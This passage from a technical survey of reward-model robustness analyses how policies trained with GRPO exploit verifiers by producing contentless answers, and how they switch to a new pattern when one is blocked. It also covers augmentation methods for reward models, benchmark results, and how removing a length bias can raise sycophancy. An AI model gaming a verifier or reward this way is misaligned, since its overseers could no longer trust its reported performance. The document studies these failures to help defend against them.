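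They then trained the policy with GRPO against seven verifiers. Of the 36 main runs, including the controls, 12 ended in exploitation. The first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false positive rate in 6, and the highest share of the policy's responses in 2. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and recorded the predictions beforehand. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

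Accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit a verifier. One verifier, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard questions, compared with one run for the original. It accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Ordinary fine-tuning had made Zhao and colleagues' verifier much safer, so fine-tuning can make a verifier more or less likely to accept contentless answers, and this effect needs to be tested separately.

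### Why hard questions matter most

Exploitation happened only on hard questions, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when more of the other responses in its group are rejected. On hard questions, the vulnerable verifiers accepted 19% to 23% of responses early in training, so each accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

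For the same reason, a pattern raises the policy's average reward only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Master-RM's added sentences lowered the worst false positive rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. If the verifier accepts 20% of the policy's ordinary responses, a contentless answer earns less reward on average than those responses at either rate. If it accepts 5%, a contentless answer earns more at the 11.5% rate but less at the 2.9% rate. If it accepts 1%, a contentless answer earns more at both. The added sentences should therefore matter most on questions that the policy can rarely answer. This is an extrapolation from a small maths policy, but the controlled study with the keyword is consistent with it. In that study, the policy didn't exploit a fault that occurred only half the time, because its honest answers already earned more reward.

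Blocking a single pattern may achieve very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern rejected by a fixed rule, to simulate a patch. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and it switched to another after delays of only 10 and 20 steps. This favours adding examples of a whole class of bad answers, as Master-RM does, over adding only the phrase on which a run collapsed.

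Newer verifiers accept fewer of the patterns, but some still accept at least one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only one of the 14, a lone symbol, but it accepted that one on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B's highest acceptance rate for any pattern was 1.5%.

Measuring exposure before training takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled the starting policy 4,000 times for each set of questions, about 5% of the responses in one training run. However, the method counts only patterns that someone has listed, and the small policy they studied may write fewer strange answers than others. Zhao and colleagues had a run collapse without any planted patterns. The measurement can also become outdated as the policy learns and its answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger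 one. Developers should therefore repeat the measurement on the policy's own responses during training.

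## Labelling, filtering and mixing the added pairs

Every augmentation method produces a large set of candidate pairs, many of them too easy and some mislabelled. The developer has to choose a loss for tied pairs, and decide which pairs to keep and how many to add to the ordinary data.

### The loss for a tie

Let $d$ be the first answer's reward minus the second's. With the tie target of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

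$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(d)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big], \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{dd}=\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$$

The loss on a tied pair is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal ($d=0$) and 1.127 when they differ by 2 ($d=2$). Because it never falls below 0.693, adding ties can raise the average training loss even if the model gives both responses in every tie the same reward. The gradient is 0 at $d=0$ and 0.38 at $d=2$, and it stays below 0.5 however large the gap. The gradient of an ordinary preference pair can approach 1, so a tie has at most about half as much effect on the rewards.

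Lu and colleagues used the squared difference $d^2$ as the loss for RRM's ties. Its gradient is 4 at $d=2$ and 12 at $d=6$, while the tie loss has a gradient of 0.50 at $d=6$. If both losses have the same weight, a badly mislabelled tie does much more damage under the squared loss.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the tie loss in a method called CROME. A language model improves or damages an answer in one named quality, such as accuracy, and CROME adds ties between two answers under an unrelated prompt. The total loss should be

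$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(d)+\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(d)$$

with $\lambda=1$. The published formula has a minus sign in front of $\lambda$, in both the main text and the appendix. Minimising that version would push tied answers apart, because a gap of 2 would contribute −1.127 to the total and no gap would contribute −0.693. This is almost certainly a misprint. The paper describes the term as pulling the two scores together, and CROME scored 81.9% on the ties section of RewardBench 2, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary reward model. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should use the plus sign.

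### Do ties help?

RRM did about as well without its ties as with them. Srivastava and colleagues tried CROME's rewritten pairs with several kinds of ties and without any. The table shows the percentage-point gain in average accuracy over RRM.

| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated prompt | 5.4 | 8.1 |
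| An answer and its paraphrase | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Two answers rewritten to match in content | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Unrelated prompts and matched content | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Neither benchmark's figures support the paper's claim that every kind of tie beat the version with none. Ties under unrelated prompts, which became part of the final method, did best on RewardBench and worst on reWordBench. Their RewardBench advantage over no ties comes almost entirely from Chat Hard, where many of the wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction. That makes sense if these ties mainly teach the model to check the prompt. A developer more worried about reworded inputs would do better with matched content, or with both kinds together.

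### Filtering by difficulty

RRM's shuffles produce 14 new pairs for each original pair, or about 9.8 million from 700,000. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model. They kept a pair if the model's probability was at least 0.2 away from the target (1 or 0 for a winner, 0.5 for a tie). Adding these pairs to the originals gave 2.4 million training examples, so about 35% of the scored pairs passed the filter.

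The rule keeps the pairs the model gets wrong and some that it gets right. If the first answer should win, the rule keeps the pair when the model gives that answer a probability of 80% or less, so the model still trains on a pair it judges correctly with 75% confidence. If the pair is a tie, the rule keeps it when the probability for the first answer is at most 30% or at least 70%.

CROME uses the same threshold. It starts with about 60,000 preference pairs and generates ten rewritten pairs and ten ties for each. Checking the rewrites and applying the difficulty filter leaves a training set about 3.5 times the original size, so about one in eight of the added pairs remains.

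Neither project's main experiments include a run without the filter. Liu and colleagues say they filtered because of the size of the data, so it's unclear whether filtering improves accuracy or only saves compute.

However, mislabelled pairs also look difficult to the baseline model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 added pairs have the wrong label, and the baseline model confidently picks the truly better answer in 85% of pairs. The filter keeps about 143 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and at least 43 of the 50 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to at least 23%. The mislabelled pairs also have the largest gradients at the start of training, because the model's predictions differ most from their labels.

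RRM's filter can keep pairs in which a harmful answer is labelled better than a refusal taken from another prompt. The filter keeps pairs whose labels conflict with the baseline's scores, and the baseline may reasonably score the refusal higher.

The team that assembled RRM's original data did the opposite and deleted pairs whose answers had similar scores, because it considered the labels on such pairs more likely to be wrong.

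Discarding pairs on which the baseline very confidently disagrees with the label would also remove cases where the baseline has a strong bias, which the new data is supposed to correct. CompassVerifier used a better filter, keeping a difficult example only if a stronger model's verdicts on it agreed.

### Errors from rewriting

A language model that rewrites answers often makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In one published example from CROME (Srivastava and colleagues), the prompt asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model is asked to make a good answer less concise. The original says that cleared land reflects less sunlight. The padded version keeps this sentence but contradicts it by adding that the planet warms because cleared land reflects more. The label is still correct because the padded answer is worse, but the two answers now differ in accuracy as well as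 conciseness. The paper also mentions rewrites that make the tone more formal or remove HTML tags.

*RATE* (Reber and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores. As a correction, it rewrites each answer twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to an answer's score for being long, and the rewriter also tidies the prose, which adds 1.0. A long original scores 3.0. The shortened version scores 3.0 − 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.2, so comparing it with the original suggests that the model penalises length. Lengthening the short version again raises the score to 4.0, and the difference between the two rewrites is the true 0.8. This correction is exact only if the tidying adds the same amount to both rewrites. It also fails if the first rewrite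 cuts a fact that the second doesn't restore.

Lu and colleagues used double rewriting to test for length bias, lengthening good answers and then shortening the results. A reward model unaffected by length would score about 50% on this test. A standard 9-billion-parameter model scored 24.6%, and their own model scored 48.0%.

RATE only measures bias, but a developer can apply its idea of comparing two rewrites to training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this in their test pairs but not in their training pairs, where only the losing answers carry the rewriter's style.

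CROME reduces this imbalance by both improving rejected answers and damaging chosen ones, labelling the first kind of rewrite as better than its source and the second as worse. Before filtering, the rewriter's style occurs about as often in winners as in losers, so it doesn't predict the label, though the filter could upset this balance if it removes more of one type than the other. One version of the matched-content ties goes further by having a language model repair a damaged answer and labelling the repaired copy as tied with the original. This trains the reward model to ignore traces of rewriting, which may partly explain why matched content did so well on reWordBench.

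### What a second check can catch

A language-model check works best for finding rewrites that failed to make the requested change. Such failures are common. Only about a quarter of the RewardExplainer rewrites for RM-Mistral-7B passed their check. In CROME's global-warming example, the check passed nine of ten rewrites. It rejected a supposedly more concise answer that had lost the table's header row, but it accepted the padded answer that contradicted itself.

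Asking about each likely side effect separately might catch more of these errors. It wouldn't help with mistakes common to both the writing and checking steps, and in CROME's diagram the same model does both. When Srivastava and colleagues used that model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge, it picked the better answer in only 69.1% of Chat Hard pairs. Deciding whether an answer has become less concise is probably easier than picking the better answer, but subtle errors are likely to get through.

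CROME's labels come from the instruction to improve or damage an answer, not from the model's own ranking of the two answers. A model can follow that instruction even if it would have difficulty ranking the answers afterwards. This may be why a reward model trained with CROME scored 87.9% on RewardBench, while Gemini itself scored 85.0%.

A check offers less protection when the developer also filters by difficulty. In the earlier example, at least 23% of the surviving pairs had the wrong label. If a checker removes 70% of those and 5% of the correct pairs, the error rate is still about 9%, above the original 5%. A person should therefore read a sample of the pairs that survive both steps. Filtering by difficulty first usually saves work, because the same pairs survive in either order and far fewer need to be checked.

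### Variety or volume?

Augmented training sets are larger, so an improvement may come from the number of examples rather than their design. The cleanest test is to train a control model on an equally large set of ordinary data, which most of the main studies didn't do.

| Method | Ordinary examples | Added examples | Control with as much ordinary data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 700,000 | 1.7 million | No |
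| CROME | 60,000 | about 150,000 | No |
| CompassVerifier | 54,420 | 42,412 | No |
| Master-RM | 160,000 | 20,000 | No |
| OffsetBias judge | 268,000 | 8,504 | No |
| RewardExplainer | 528 to 811 | 528 to 811 | Yes |

The missing control hardly matters for OffsetBias, which added only 3% to its data, but it matters much more for RRM and CROME. Both trained for one epoch, so their models went through about 3.5 times as many examples as the ordinary reward models they were compared with.

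Srivastava and colleagues partly address this by varying the amount of data. RRM scored 82.5% on RewardBench with about 230,000 examples and gained almost nothing from 50% more. CROME scored 87.9% with 230,000 examples and 86.0% with a third fewer. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain CROME's lead over RRM. But the researchers didn't train the baseline, an ordinary reward model, on 230,000 ordinary pairs, so the amount of data could still account for some of CROME's 7-point lead over it.

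Lu and colleagues ran a size-matched comparison on the decoder that reconstructs the prompt from an answer, not on a reward model. They trained the decoder on three datasets: 20,000 prompts with one answer each, 80,000 prompts with one answer each, and 20,000 prompts with four answers each. In the third, the three extra answers to each prompt came from different large language models.

The test used 300 human-preferred answers and rewrites that were either longer or more sycophantic. The decoder counted as right if it had a lower error on the original answer.

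| Training data | Helpfulness | Maths | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one answer each | 73% | 94% | 71% | 79.3% |
| 80,000 prompts, one answer each | 75% | 98% | 77% | 83.3% |
| 20,000 prompts, four answers each | 86% | 93% | 84% | 87.7% |

Using four times as much data of the same kind raised accuracy by 4 points, while using the same number of examples with more answers per prompt raised it by 8.4 points. This fits the theory behind the decoder. Four answers to one prompt share their subject but differ in style, so the decoder can reduce its average error only by relying on what they share.

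The difference between the two larger datasets is only 13 test pairs out of 300, and Lu and colleagues used this same test to choose the best epoch for each decoder. The 80,000 prompts did better on maths. The extra answers may have helped because strong models wrote them, not just because they varied.

More importantly, the decoder doesn't learn preferences at all. It picked the chosen answer over the rejected one about 48% of the time with every dataset. The result is a reason to collect several answers per prompt, but it is weak evidence on whether counterfactual pairs work better than an equal number of ordinary ones. RewardExplainer's control, where ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement, is better evidence.

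### How much to add

In both RRM and CROME, added pairs make up about 70% of the training set. This did little harm to CROME's accuracy on ordinary pairs. On held-out data from its original source, CROME scored 74.0% and the standard model 74.6%. CROME's loss weights every pair equally, so the influence of ties depends on how many there are. A developer who wants to halve that influence can set $\lambda$, the weight on ties, to 0.5 or drop half the ties.

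Targeted pairs need more care because they push the model in one direction. Adding more than about 1,000 of them made Adv-RM's policies worse, and REFORM's BeaverTails model performed close to chance when trained without any ordinary data.

The quality of the ordinary data can matter as much as the augmentation. Srivastava and colleagues trained standard reward models on 20,000 pairs from each of two collections. The average score over RewardBench's four categories was 78.7% with UltraFeedback and 85.4% with Skywork. That difference is as large as CROME's gain over the standard model on the full UltraFeedback data. Augmentation still helped on Skywork, where RRM reached 88.6% and CROME 90.4%. A developer with weak preference data should look for a better collection before spending much on rewriting the existing one.

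## How far the gains hold across domains

A reward model's average score can rise even when it does worse on the prompts a developer cares about most. RewardBench's categories allow a first check for this, and RRM is a good method to check because two teams have published category scores for it. Liu and colleagues trained RRM on their mix of 700,000 preference pairs, and Srivastava and colleagues later retrained it on other data as a baseline for CROME.

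### Category scores for RRM and CROME

In RRM's own study, the average rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The rerun used UltraFeedback, a general preference collection, with three base models and two formats, pairwise and Bradley–Terry. One more run used 20,000 pairs from the Skywork collection.

Each cell lists the accuracies of an ordinary reward model, RRM and CROME, in that order. The first row has no CROME score. The table omits Chat, where every model scored between 92% and 98%.

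| Data, base model and format | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM's own mix, Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 80.6 → 84.2 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 → 82.5 → 87.8 | 63.6 → 71.1 → 72.3 | 77.5 → 74.7 → 87.1 | 85.9 → 87.3 → 94.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 → 83.5 → 85.5 | 58.9 → 69.2 → 65.8 | 69.3 → 73.1 → 84.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 → 95.7 |
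| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 → 82.0 → 83.2 | 52.9 → 64.8 → 61.7 | 74.0 → 75.3 → 82.2 | 88.7 → 90.9 → 92.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7 → 78.2 → 80.8 | 46.3 → 59.7 → 58.7 | 68.0 → 72.4 → 78.9 | 79.4 → 82.7 → 88.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 → 66.2 → 70.7 | 33.3 → 43.8 → 50.0 | 42.0 → 47.6 → 55.1 | 46.7 → 79.4 → 85.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5 → 67.0 → 72.5 | 38.3 → 49.3 → 53.6 | 50.2 → 50.1 → 60.0 | 79.3 → 73.4 → 83.5 |
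| Skywork, 20,000 pairs | 85.4 → 88.6 → 90.4 | 75.2 → 82.1 → 83.4 | 88.7 → 90.1 → 91.4 | 84.0 → 87.4 → 90.8 |

The first two rows use the same base model and format, but RRM's effects on safety and reasoning change sign between them. In the original study, safety rose from 78.54% to 83.90% and reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. In the rerun, safety fell from 77.48% to 74.70% and reasoning rose from 85.88% to 87.27%.

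Srivastava and colleagues trained each Gemma-2-9B model three times, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. By a rough calculation, the fall in Safety is about three standard errors, so it is probably real for that set-up, while the rise in Reasoning is just under two and could be chance. Liu and colleagues give no error estimates, but a 4-point fall over 1,431 pairs is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions alone.

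Liu and colleagues suspect that the Reasoning score fell because cues unrelated to the prompt matter less in maths and code. That could explain why RRM didn't help, but not why it lowered the score. The starting score may matter more. Their data included about 160,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems, and their ordinary model already scored 94.6% on Reasoning, the highest of any ordinary model in the table. It therefore had little to gain.

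The Safety results are also hard to predict from the method. RRM can label a harmful answer as better than a refusal borrowed from another prompt, which should lower Safety. This mislabelling should be most common in Liu and colleagues' own mix because it contains a safety collection, yet Safety rose by 5.4 points with that mix.

RRM's only consistent effect is on Chat Hard, where it beat the ordinary model in all eight rows, by 6.9 to 14.0 points. This fits RRM's focus on the prompt, since many wrong answers in that category respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety and Reasoning each rose in six of the eight rows, but the effect varies too much with the data, the base model and the format to conclude that RRM helps or harms either domain. With Gemma-2-2B, RRM raised the Reasoning score by 32.6 points in one format and lowered it by 5.9 in the other. The large gain was over an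 ordinary model that scored below chance, so it mostly shows that the ordinary training had failed.

### Where CROME gains and where it trails RRM

With the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, CROME averaged 87.84%, 5.3 points above RRM. Most of this lead comes from Safety (12.4 points) and Reasoning (7.1 points). CROME was also steadier than RRM and beat the ordinary model on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning in all seven rows that include it.

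The Safety gain depends heavily on the training data. CROME improved on the ordinary model by 9.7 points with UltraFeedback but only 2.7 with Skywork. An ordinary model trained on 20,000 Skywork pairs scored 88.7%, higher than CROME trained on all of UltraFeedback and its rewrites (87.1%). Much of CROME's gain with UltraFeedback may therefore come from supplying something that UltraFeedback lacks and Skywork already has.

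CROME trails RRM on Chat Hard by 3.3 points with the Bradley–Terry version of Gemma-2-9B, and by 3.1 and 1.0 points with the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It also trails by 3.3 points with the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model when a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, writes the rewrites. A likely reason is that RRM trains directly on pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. CROME uses other prompts only for ties, which never show the model that an on-topic answer should win. The ties still matter for Chat Hard, since without them CROME's pairwise Gemma-2-9B model scored 7.0 points below RRM.

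CROME's robustness to reworded inputs is also uneven across domains. Over 23 edits from reWordBench, it beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points, but three jailbreak edits account for about 60% of that lead. On an edit that appends code, it did 31.1 points worse than RRM with Gemma-2-9B and 19.8 points better with Qwen2.5-7B. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well CROME handles spurious cues very unlike those in its training pairs.

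A higher Safety score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will select safer answers. Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-N on WildGuardTest, which includes harmful prompts, and measured how often the selected answer complied. With two samples, the rate was 32% to 33% for all three models. With 32 samples, it was 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for CROME. Selecting from more samples therefore made the answers more harmful with all three models, though least with CROME. CROME led RRM by 12 points on RewardBench but by 2.3 points here.

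### The same models on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a better test of whether the gains carry over because most of its prompts are unseen. Srivastava and colleagues report scores on it for all three models.

| Section | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7% | 55.8% | 65.3% |
| Precise instruction following | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| Maths | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Safety | 54.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% |
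| Focus (staying on topic) | 58.6% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Ties | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |

CROME's Safety gain carries over, and so does the ability of both methods to detect off-topic answers. CROME's 8.5-point gain on RewardBench's Reasoning category does not carry over to maths, where it scored 2.2 points below the ordinary model. That difference is only about four questions, inferred from the percentages, so it doesn't show that CROME made the model worse at maths.

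There are two plausible reasons. RewardBench's Reasoning category contains code as well as maths, and RewardBench 2 doesn't test code separately. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the format of the final result also reveals the label.

RRM's overall gain of 4.0 points comes mostly from Focus, where it gained 16.6 points, while it lost 2.9 points on Factuality. A developer who mainly wants a reward model to catch false statements would have little reason to choose RRM on this evidence.

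### Length in the rerun

RRM's clearest effect on policies in the original study was shorter answers, but this did not recur in the rerun. Both teams trained Gemma-2-9B-IT with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval-2. In the original study, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points and made answers 29% shorter. In the rerun, it raised the win rate by only 3.8 points, from 52.4% to 56.2%, and made answers 6% longer.

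The gain may have been smaller in the rerun partly because the ordinary reward model had less to correct. Its policy already had a length-controlled win rate of 52.4%, compared with 33.5% in the original study. But the ordinary model still had a length bias. In the 761 RewardBench pairs where the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, it was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 83.2% for CROME.

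ODIN's results differed even more between the studies. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points in the original study but lowered it by 11 points in the rerun, where its answers were about half as long as the ordinary policy's. CROME's policy had the highest length-controlled win rate in the rerun (59.9%), but its raw win rate was slightly lower than that of RRM's policy (78.5% against 79.6%).

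### When the user asks for a style

All these methods treat some features of style as spurious. This is wrong when the prompt asks for a particular style, the case that *RMGAP* (May 2026) tests. It covers 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They also wrote a prompt to suit each answer.

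With this design, a reward model can't do well by always scoring a style high or low, because the formal answer is better than the casual one under the first prompt and worse under another. A model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of the pairs right and picks the best of four answers 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models and judges tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of pairs right. It scored about 73% on chat and safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. It picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. A much larger general model, Qwen3-235B, had almost the same accuracy when asked to rank all four answers. But when the prompt was reworded twice without changing the requested style, Qwen3-235B kept the same ranking in 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

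The domain scores in *RMGAP* and RewardBench measure different things. The maths and code answers in *RMGAP* all passed a correctness check, so its reasoning score measures whether a model can match a style of explanation, not whether it can find the right solution. Its safety prompts all sound worrying but are harmless.

*RMGAP* shows that current reward models already have low accuracy on style requests, but it doesn't compare training with and without augmentation, so it can't show that augmentation makes them worse. The risk depends on the kind of augmented pair. RRM's ties are fairly safe, because neither answer responds to the prompt. A tie between two on-topic answers with the same content but different styles is wrong if the prompt asked for one of those styles. A pair that labels jargon as rejected is also wrong if the prompt came from a specialist who wanted it. Developers can leave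 such prompts out when making these pairs.

Another option is to train on data built like *RMGAP*. Each answer in a set of four wins three comparisons and loses three, so no style predicts the label and the model has to use the prompt. The labels would need more checking than RMGAP's received, because language models wrote and reviewed all of its prompts and answers, and people inspected only a random 20% of the tasks. Real users also rarely describe the style they want as clearly as its prompts do.

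### Robot videos as a case outside text

Augmentation can also supply a kind of example that the original data lacks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) did this for a reward model that takes an instruction and a video of a robot, and scores the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of successful demonstrations, so those videos all have a score of 5.

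They made failures from these successes in two ways:

- Relabelled instructions: the video stays the same and the instruction changes. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf earns partial credit, and an instruction to clean the pot earns none.
- Shortened videos: the instruction stays the same and the video stops early, before the robot has finished.

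Like RRM, the first method pairs an answer with a different prompt, but it uses a related instruction chosen by a language model instead of a random one. The second resembles Master-RM's use of first sentences as wrong answers, but it gives partial credit for progress. A vision-language model checked the examples from both methods and discarded those whose score didn't fit the video.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on these examples and RoboArena, a collection of successful and failed attempts by real robots that people had scored. The table shows the average gap between the 4-billion-parameter model's scores and the correct ones, so lower is better.

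| Training data | Error on all tests | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Original videos only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| With relabelled instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on the original videos alone made the model worse overall than no training, probably because it learned that almost every video outside RoboArena deserves a 5. Adding both kinds of failure cut the error from 1.450 to 0.845. But the failures in the tests outside RoboArena were made with the same two methods as the added ones, though people checked each one. On RoboArena's natural failures, the added examples made no real difference. The model had already trained on natural failures from that type of robot, so this result doesn't show whether constructed failures can replace natural ones when none are available.

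A test with a real robot arm gives some evidence that the final model can handle natural failures. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy on two tasks, with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter version of their model. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. Success reached 75% and 90% with human rewards, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The team didn't repeat the policy training with a reward model built without the added failures, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the augmentation contributed.

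### Newer base models and independent tests

The evidence for RRM and CROME comes from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and the evidence for OffsetBias and Master-RM also comes from 2024 models. Results on the newer Qwen3 family are mixed. DynaCF improved RM-Bench scores there, but RewardExplainer's targeted pairs had almost no advantage over ordinary data. The benefit in *RoboReward* was large, but its original data contained almost no failures outside RoboArena.

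Newer reward models often have better training data as well as newer base models, so these results don't show that augmentation is less necessary for newer base models. *RMGAP* partly separates the two factors. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B got 64.7% of pairs right. Its successor on the same base model got 68.0%, and the successor's Qwen3-8B version got 70.0%. More of the improvement came with the new training recipe than with the new base model.

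Several outside teams, including Bukharin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, have rerun RRM as a baseline for a competing method. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, so these comparisons may understate RRM's performance. The CROME scores above come from the team that developed it, so they may overstate its performance.

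## When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model usually has several biases, and the features it overrates tend to be correlated. Correcting for one feature can therefore change how far a policy exploits the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that ordinary tests can't detect this change. Those tests score a fixed set of answers, but the damage appears in the answers a policy writes after training against the corrected reward model.

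### An example with length and sycophancy

Suppose three features describe every answer: length, sycophancy and quality. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the starting policy's answers. The reward model computes

$$r = 1.0\times\text{length}+0.5\times\text{sycophancy}+1.0\times\text{quality}$$

Users care only about quality. Among the starting policy's answers, sycophantic ones tend to be shorter (a correlation of −0.4 with length) and better ones tend to be longer (0.3). Sycophancy and quality are uncorrelated.

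Training raises the reward but penalises movement away from the starting policy, with strength $\beta$. If the features follow a normal distribution, the trained policy's average for a feature is found by taking that feature's weight, adding every other feature's weight times its correlation with that feature, and dividing the total by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, average sycophancy is 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.1. The developer then removes the length term from the reward and trains again.

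| Average in the trained policy's answers | With the length term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

When the length bonus is removed, sycophancy rises even though its weight in the reward is still 0.5. The bonus had been suppressing sycophancy, because sycophantic answers are short. Quality falls because the bonus had also favoured thorough answers.

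With $a$ for the weight on length, and $\rho_s$ and $\rho_q$ for the correlations of length with sycophancy and quality, the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{sycophancy}}=-\frac{\rho_s a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_q a}{\beta}$$

So removing a bias doesn't always strengthen another. If sycophantic answers were longer than average, removing the length bonus would reduce sycophancy too.

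Removing one bias can also strengthen an uncorrelated one if the training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as many do. If the terms in the example are uncorrelated, removing the length term lowers the reward's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.12. Dividing by the smaller number increases the effective weights on sycophancy and quality by 34% each.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

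Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. In the proof, they keep the test set, the reward model and the correction the same and change only the starting policy.

| Correlation of length with sycophancy | Correlation of length with quality | Change in sycophancy | Change in quality | Outcome |
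|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more sycophancy |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Any benchmark score would be identical in all four rows. This proves that substitution can escape a benchmark, but not that it often happens.

A second theorem states that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring quality and every listed spurious cue in the policy's answers, with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is still useful as a list of what to measure, but it assumes that the developer can measure quality well and has listed the right cues.

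The paper's definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious cue, including a decrease. A length correction that also reduced sycophancy would count as contaminated, so developers should check the direction of each change as well as the label.

### What happened when a policy trained with a length penalty

To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

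| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage.

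It is less clear that a shift towards confidence caused the damage, because stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The policy may instead have left out useful working or detail, which would make this mostly an overcorrection for length. The penalty was also a fixed size, regardless of how strongly the reward model favoured length, so it may have done more than cancel an existing bias.

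Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, although a separate study by the same team gives a reason to expect that it would. They analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A preference for short answers could therefore favour endorsement. This correlation is necessary for substitution, but the training run shows that it isn't always enough.

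### A correction that works on average but not within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. They applied it to five reward models and used each for best-of-N selection. Across the pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

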